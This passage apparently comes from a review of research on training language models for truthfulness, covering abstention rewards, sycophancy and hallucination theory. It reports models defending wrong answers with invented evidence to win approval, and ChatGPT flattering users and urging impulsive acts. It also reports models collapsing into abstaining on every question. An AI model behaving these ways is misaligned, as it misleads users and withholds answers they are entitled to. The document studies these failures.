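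If the model wrote two leaflets about the HPV vaccine, each containing ten claims, a leaflet with nine supported claims would rank above one with seven, and nobody would have to read either.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question, and Llama answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so a claim about a birth year scores 0.95 if 19 of the 20 answers give the same year. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

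| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| Pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| Pairs ranked by the model's consistency | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Training on pairs ranked by an automatic check against Wikipedia cut errors by more than half in biographies and by about half in medical answers, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. Because the same checker also graded the results, the model might have learned to score well on the checker without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues hired people to check a sample of answers from the older Llama 1. By their count, the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical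 answers, so most of the gain was real. The experiment covered only small models and only topics with a Wikipedia article.

Consistency is a weaker guide to truth. Models tend to give varying answers when they are guessing, so checking for consistency should catch an invented date. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it 20 times out of 20, and rewarding consistency would then reinforce the falsehood.

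Scoring an answer by its share of correct claims can also reward a model for leaving claims out. When Tian and colleagues trained Llama 1 on consistency, the average number of wrong claims per biography fell from 12.16 to 2.94, but the average number of correct claims also fell, from 13.78 to 10.59.

Another problem is that DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer. If that answer contains nine true claims and one false one, training makes the false one more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by scoring each sentence separately. The model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

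### Scoring abstentions separately from errors

When a model doesn't know an answer, the most truthful reply is "I don't know", but ordinary training on correct answers can make that reply rarer. In *TruthRL* (2026, first released in September 2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on correct answers to factual questions. When the model had no documents to consult, its share of wrong answers on new questions rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, and its share of right answers fell from 40.1% to 28.9%. Wei and colleagues think this happens because the model doesn't know many of the training answers, and so learns to answer even when it has no basis for an answer.

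One remedy is to change those training examples. Wei and colleagues asked the model each question 256 times, and if it never answered correctly, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" before fine-tuning. This model made fewer errors than the one fine-tuned on correct answers alone, but it answered only 25.8% of the questions correctly and abstained on some that it could have answered.

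TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead, with three possible rewards:

- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

A language model acts as the judge, comparing each answer with a known correct one. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This gives each answer an advantage:

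Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. TruthRL also uses a KL penalty, as RLHF does.

Suppose the model answers the question "When did US regulators first approve an HPV vaccine?" eight times. Two answers give the correct year, 2006, three are "I don't know", and three give other years.

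Many developers would reward only accuracy, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The mean reward is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73, while abstentions and errors each have an advantage of (−1 + 0.5) / 0.87, or −0.58. Grading on accuracy alone therefore favours guessing, because training discourages admitting ignorance as much as inventing a year.

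With TruthRL's rewards, the mean reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.78. A right answer now has an advantage of +1.44, an abstention +0.16 and an error −1.12. Training therefore makes the model slightly more likely to abstain and much less likely to invent a year.

The same reward of 0 discourages abstention when the model knows the answer. If six of the eight answers were right, one was wrong and one was an abstention, the mean would rise to 0.625 and the abstention's advantage would be −0.90. The developer therefore doesn't have to work out beforehand which questions the model can answer. Wei and colleagues tried adding that information to the reward, but it didn't help. They suggest that a list drawn up before training goes out of date as the model changes.

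### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained the models on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's results, in percentages, on CRAG's test questions when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
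| Supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 48.4 | 18.5 | 33.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 or −1 | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
| TruthRL, +1, 0 or −1 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the reward for abstaining. Changing that reward halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than 4 percentage points.

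The training also improved answers on three question sets that it had not included. With documents available, wrong answers fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on NaturalQuestions, from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA and from 73.0% to 15.9% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Right answers increased on all three.

Without documents, the loss of correct answers was greater. Averaged over the four sets, wrong answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. On MuSiQue, the model abstained about 91% of the time and answered 3.6% of the questions correctly, less than half its earlier share.

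A model could lower its error rate by abstaining at random, so it matters which questions it declines. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model fine-tuned on correct answers was wrong nearly every time. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics unlike anything in the training, the TruthRL model abstained on only 2.7% of problems, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. Both results suggest that the model had learned something about the limits of its knowledge.

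The benefit was smaller for larger models, which made fewer errors before training. On CRAG, wrong answers fell from 45.4% to 16.2% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and from 27.1% to 18.2% for one with 32 billion. The largest model that Wei and colleagues trained, Llama 3.3 70B, was wrong 17.3% of the time after training, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 got more questions right, about 67% compared with about 58% for Llama.

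When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with simple rules for recognising a correct answer, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The rules probably rejected many correct answers because they were worded differently, which made abstaining the safest reply. The researchers also tried DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, but the model still gave wrong answers 43.7% of the time, no better than before training. Using new pairs after each round lowered that rate to 29.5% by the third round, but it rose again in the fourth. GRPO may do better because it always compares answers that the current version of the model has just written.

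### How much to reward an abstention

The reward for abstaining determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, a model with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average by answering. That exceeds an abstention reward of a only when p is greater than (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of a and tested it on CRAG.

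| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

In the worked group of eight answers, these rewards would give an abstention an advantage of −0.24, +0.16 and +0.52.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, because it gives the highest score when they subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. A developer might reasonably prefer that model for a medical chatbot, but probably not for a quiz app.

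Small changes in the reward can also have large effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues trained two small models, IBM's Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion). They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as an option. All figures except the rewards are percentages.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite: right | Granite: abstained | Granite: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
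|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 46.4 | 60.0 | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 15.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 | 55.7 | 16.0 | 27.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 41.0 | 10.3 |

When abstaining earned a reward of 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, while Qwen still answered more than half of the questions. Their accuracy before training may explain the difference. Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer, so answering every question would earn it −0.06 on average, less than always abstaining would earn even at a reward of 0. Qwen got 67.5% right, so answering everything would earn it 0.35, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. A weak model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones therefore earns the most by always abstaining. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of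 a few points mean little, but Granite's drop to no answers is far too large to be chance.

Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem with open-ended mathematics. Granite almost never abstained on these questions, so GRPO had no abstentions to reward, and after training the model still never abstained. They then added a step before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". The resulting model abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. The untrained model had got 54% wrong, while reinforcement learning without the extra step had produced a model that got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, adding the fine-tuning step reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points and right answers by 31.

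#### The abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) examines why this kind of training can collapse, a problem it calls the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions. In such a group, abstentions have a positive advantage if they earn any more than errors. The size of the gap makes no difference, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. With four abstentions and four errors, the advantages are +1 for abstentions and −1 for errors, whether an abstention earns 0 or −0.9.

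Many such groups together push the model towards abstaining on everything. Once it does, all the answers in each group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's rewards in batches of 64, it quickly reached 100% abstention. Larger batches made the problem less severe, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

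KARL bases the reward for each answer on the group of answers sampled for the same question. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers earn +1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer on those questions have no effect on training. The second stage applies the full rule to every question.

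The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on NaturalQuestions, which Gao and colleagues also used for training.

| Training | Right (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthRL's rewards | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Training with KARL preserved more right answers than training with TruthRL's rewards, but it also left more wrong ones. The pattern was similar on biomedical questions that neither model had trained on. The KARL model answered 57.7% of them correctly and 9.5% incorrectly, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% for the model trained with TruthRL's rewards.

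Which method is better depends on how harmful an error is. On NaturalQuestions, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 26.3% of questions correctly and 24.2% incorrectly when trained with KARL, compared with 11.9% and 5.1% when trained with TruthRL's rewards. TruthRL scores higher when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, by 6.8 to 2.1. KARL scores higher on the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, which penalises frequent abstention more, by 51.3 to 26.0.

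KARL's rule also treats a lucky guess as knowledge. In the vaccine example, two of the eight answers were right, so KARL would give an abstention an advantage of −0.58, the same as an error. If the model had only a one-in-ten chance of being right each time, 57% of groups of eight would still contain at least one right answer. In those groups, training would discourage the model from abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong.

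When Gao and colleagues used the simpler first-stage reward for all of the questions, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage then had no abstentions to reinforce, and the finished model was wrong 44.5% of the time.

All of these experiments use short questions with known answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three values is less suited to long or open-ended answers. A conversation about whether a vaccine made a user's sister infertile, for example, has no answer key. Developers train models for such conversations partly on other qualities, such as a pleasant manner or users' approval, which can make the models less truthful.

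### Training for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots had made. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

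Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind the most.

The reward model made the chatbots more persuasive by 2.32 percentage points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but did not make the chatbots significantly more persuasive. The fall in accuracy therefore came from selecting replies for persuasiveness, not from further training itself. The fall was small, but the reward model only chose between replies. Reinforcement learning against the same score, which the researchers did not test, would change the model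 itself and might have a larger effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a much bigger difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. They attribute the difference to changes in OpenAI's post-training, but outsiders can't tell which change was responsible.

The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, and as they made more claims, a larger share were wrong. Instructing GPT-4o's March version to argue using facts and evidence reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look like a by-product of rewarding models for the amount of evidence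 they give without checking its accuracy. If so, penalizing false claims might reduce persuasiveness only slightly.

### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model less truthful without using any score that favours false answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots. They had a language model rewrite the chatbots' replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama and Qwen families, on the rewritten conversations.

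The researchers tested the models before and after training them to be warmer, using questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on general knowledge (4.9 points). The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

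The gap in errors between the warm models and the originals widened when users said something about themselves, reaching 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Someone who writes in distress that she knows the vaccine harmed her sister is therefore more likely to have a false belief confirmed than someone who asks neutrally.

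Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm style therefore appears to cause the extra errors, rather than fine-tuning in general. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

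The experiment does not show why warmth has this effect. Warm people often soften bad news, and the models may have learned that association from their pretraining text. Alternatively, the rewriting model may have softened some corrections in the training conversations, despite instructions to keep the content the same. The cold rewrites would not have had that fault, so the comparison with cold training can't rule out this explanation.

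The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and most scored just as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests before a release would have missed the problem. In April 2026, *Nature* published the study under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

### Training for approval

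People who compare answers can prefer a wrong one if it is convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. In one version of the experiment, the reward came from a model trained on users' general preferences between chatbots. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

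After the model was trained, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but it was hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. According to the evaluators, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. A programming experiment gave similar results.

Many people took the result as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast serious doubt on it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the original experiment's code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

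Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer Llama model, gave both models the full story and had the trained model write out its reasoning. The trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the text accounts for much of the difference. Wen replied that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other aids that this reward model lacked.

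The re-examination covers only one of the experiment's three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on approval can encourage a model to mislead. Together, the two studies suggest that this danger depends on what the judge can check. Training rewarded persuasive arguments when the judge had no access to the facts, and accuracy improved when the judge had access.

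#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users are often as poorly informed as that judge. They may ask about vaccines because they don't know the answer, yet they can still rate the chatbot's response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's hidden instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

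OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

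OpenAI's pre-release checks failed to stop the sycophantic update. The update generally did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. Their approval was poor evidence, because users are likely to approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release.

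This account is valuable because outsiders rarely learn how a company's training went wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings.

Suppose the woman who believes that the HPV vaccine made her sister infertile rates eight answers. Three agree with her, and she gives each a thumbs-up, worth +1. Two correct her and three say that nobody can know the cause in her sister's case, and she gives all five a thumbs-down, worth −1. TruthRL's formula gives each answer that agrees with her an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others −0.77. The same algorithm halved errors on CRAG, but here it would make the false answer more likely, because its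 only information about truth is the scores it receives. A developer who adds a reward for approval therefore has to keep a reward for accuracy strong enough to outweigh it. That is hardest in conversations like this one, where users can rate every answer but no answer key exists.

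## Mathematical arguments about the limits of the training

Rewarding a model for abstaining can halve its errors, but many of those errors originate in pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit on how often a well-fitted base model will make them in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April as a revision of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They also argue that most tests of language models reward guessing. Other theorists have tried to explain why refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and why later training on harmless material can undo that training. All of these proofs simplify real models, so even a correct theorem may describe a real chatbot poorly.

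### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues show that writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. They do this by turning any base model into a judge. First they divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, counting "I don't know" as valid, and assume that the training text contains no errors. The judge then takes a test in which half of the items come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a text if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. For every base model,

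error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid texts, so the second term is small when there are far more erroneous texts than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the judge accepts training text and how often it accepts the model's own text.

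The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If it rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model must write rejected texts, as a group, about as often as they occur in the training text. The valid ones can't account for all of that probability, so the rest falls on errors.

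Suppose a certain nurse's birthday is missing from a base model's training text, which always gives a date when it mentions a birthday. The model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. This includes the true birthdays, which make up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

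The bound is only informative if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the accepted texts too much total probability, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to lower them.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends on how often each fact appears. They assume that every question has one correct answer, drawn at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and only one way of writing it. Let s be the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

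error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

That figure leaves out the correction terms, which matter when there are few examples. With 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, they lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to 18.9% for a billion training examples and to 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so with enough examples nobody could prove a much higher minimum.

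The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birds in a survey belong to species that the surveyors saw only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those because it can memorise only the ones it has seen.

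This fits some of what people observe. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the predicted relationship between errors, calibration and facts seen only once.

The bound gives only a minimum, and models often make errors for other reasons. They are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such facts. Their preprint also describes how DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the question contained all the information it needed. The company's reasoning model R1 used a better method, spelling out the word and counting the Ds, and answered correctly.

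The theorem about rare facts covers only some of the falsehoods that a model might state about the HPV vaccine. It would apply to the infertility rate among vaccinated women in one small town if a single local report had printed the figure. It doesn't cover the claim that the vaccine causes infertility, because that claim is an imitative falsehood and the proof assumes that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the model's error rate further, but they don't calculate by how much.

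### Why the bound does not make hallucination inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue in their preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, so these results do not prove that chatbots will always hallucinate. Someone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it look up a fixed list of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else.

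Such a system doesn't violate the bound, because it is badly calibrated in the proof's sense. If a model always replies "I don't know", the judge accepts everything it writes but almost none of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound doesn't require the model to make any errors. Post-training can move a model in this direction because it doesn't reward the model only for predicting text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The mathematics therefore sets no minimum error rate for a finished chatbot. It does imply that a model can avoid errors on facts it can't know only by leaving those questions unanswered, a drawback that also appeared in the experiments with TruthRL and KARL.

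### Why common tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess, even if post-training can teach them to abstain, because of the tests that developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing just as an accuracy-only reward does in training. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

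Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance might score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

A penalty for errors can set a minimum confidence for answering, as the reward for abstaining does in TruthRL. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is greater than t. With t at 0.75, each error loses 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is a mistake.) The guess with a 30% chance now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better.

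Examiners have used penalties like this for decades, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. They would do this in established benchmarks as well as in specialised tests of hallucination. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do.

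#### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested four models on the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA to see which scoring rules would encourage a developer to reduce hallucinations. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows average scores per question.

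| Model | No penalty, rule unstated: ordinary | No penalty, rule unstated: with check | Errors cost 1, rule stated: ordinary | Errors cost 1, rule stated: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring deducted a point for each error and the question included this rule, the check improved every score.

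The improvement here depends mostly on the penalty. When the researchers applied it without telling the models, the check still improved all four scores, raising GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues report that the check also helped when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but they changed the procedure in that condition. The model had to pick the better of its two answers, so it never abstained, and the result is not evidence about abstention.

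A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how misleading accuracy can be. With no stated rule about guessing, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But while o4-mini was wrong on 76.8%, GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% because it abstained on most questions. With an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

Stating the rule did not make the models follow it well. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four larger models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment also involved no training. It shows which scoring rules favour a model that abstains, but not that developers would train more cautious models if the benchmarks changed. GPT-5-mini abstained often, which suggests that developers can already make a model more cautious if they accept some loss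 of accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. Someone asking about vaccine side effects won't specify a penalty, so the model would still have to judge how much an error matters.

### Why refusals may be only a few tokens deep

Changing how tests treat uncertainty wouldn't make a model refuse to write a scare post. Theorists studying refusals have concentrated on which part of an answer the training affects.

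The first measurements came from Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, Google's family of open models. At each position in an answer, they measured how much the two versions differed in the probabilities they gave to the next token, using the KL divergence:

Σᵥ π(v) log( π(v) / π₀(v) )

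Here π is the safety-trained model, π₀ is the base model, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Suppose the base model begins a refusal 10% of the time and the trained model 95% of the time. If we distinguish only between starting a refusal and not starting one, the divergence at the first token is about 2.0. If the models later assign probabilities of 97% and 98% to the next token of the refusal, the divergence there is about 0.002.

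Qi and colleagues found this pattern in real models, which differed greatly from their base models at the first few tokens but soon hardly at all. Researchers call this shallow alignment. The model has learned how to begin a refusal, but further into an answer it behaves much like the base model. If it gets past the opening of the scare post without refusing, its training does little to make it stop.

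#### Little signal from near-certain tokens

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives shallow alignment from the way language models continue text. Its main premise is that after a certain point in either a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model assigns almost all the probability to one token at each step.

A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, a small increase in its score raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training can therefore have very little effect on the probability of a token that is already almost certain.

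The training signal is also weaker for tokens the model already considers probable. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p, whose gradient with respect to the token's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.95 for the first token of a refusal if its probability is 0.05, but only 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99. In DPO, the gradient for each token in both answers of a pair also contains that token's 1 − p. DPO therefore pushes down the opening of a rejected scare post strongly but the later words only weakly, because the opening makes them highly probable.

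Lyu and colleagues prove that, if their premise holds, these weak signals leave the later tokens close to where they were in the base model throughout training. The proof also assumes small training steps and a limit on the total distance that training can move the parameters, so it is less informative about long or aggressive training.

Lyu and colleagues accept that the premise of near-certainty is an idealisation. They measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but then levelled off at around 0.5. Since p(1 − p) is largest at 0.5, the average token's probability could still change substantially. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, which has many ways to say the same thing. They treat the measurements as support for a weaker version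 of the premise, which the theorem doesn't cover.

#### No signal once the harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that later tokens are predictable. Young considers reinforcement learning that reduces a harm score while a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model. A token contributes to the training signal only if choosing a different token would change the expected harm of the model's possible continuations.

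Suppose a starting model writes the scare post 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. If the post has a harm score of 1 and a refusal has a score of 0, the expected harm is 0.9 before the answer begins. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, the expected harm then becomes 0 or 1, and the variance due to that token is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After "I can't", the model might be about as likely to continue with "write" as with "help with", but the expected harm is 0 in both cases, so this token adds no variance and provides no training signal.

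This fills a gap left by the measured probabilities of 0.5, because a token can be uncertain without affecting harm. Young assumes that the first few tokens determine how harmful the answer is, which is plausible for a plain refusal but less so for some disinformation. A post that opens with "Many parents have heard that the HPV vaccine causes infertility" could go on to refute or endorse the claim. If the harm depends on a later sentence, the theorem allows a training signal at that sentence.

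Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment", however well the training works. This is a stronger claim than the zero-signal theorem, which covers only each token's direct contribution. The same parameters produce every token, so training on the opening tokens can also change later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that presenting DPO's examples in a different order made the training's effect 2.7 times stronger at tokens 20 to 100, so the depth of alignment can vary even with a standard method.

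Young also proposes a different objective, which penalises the model at every position for failing to return to a refusal. Once the harm is already determined, a penalty of strength b multiplies the odds of returning to a refusal by eᵇ. If a model would return 1% of the time, a strength of 5 would raise that to 60%. Training designed to deepen refusals uses a similar idea.

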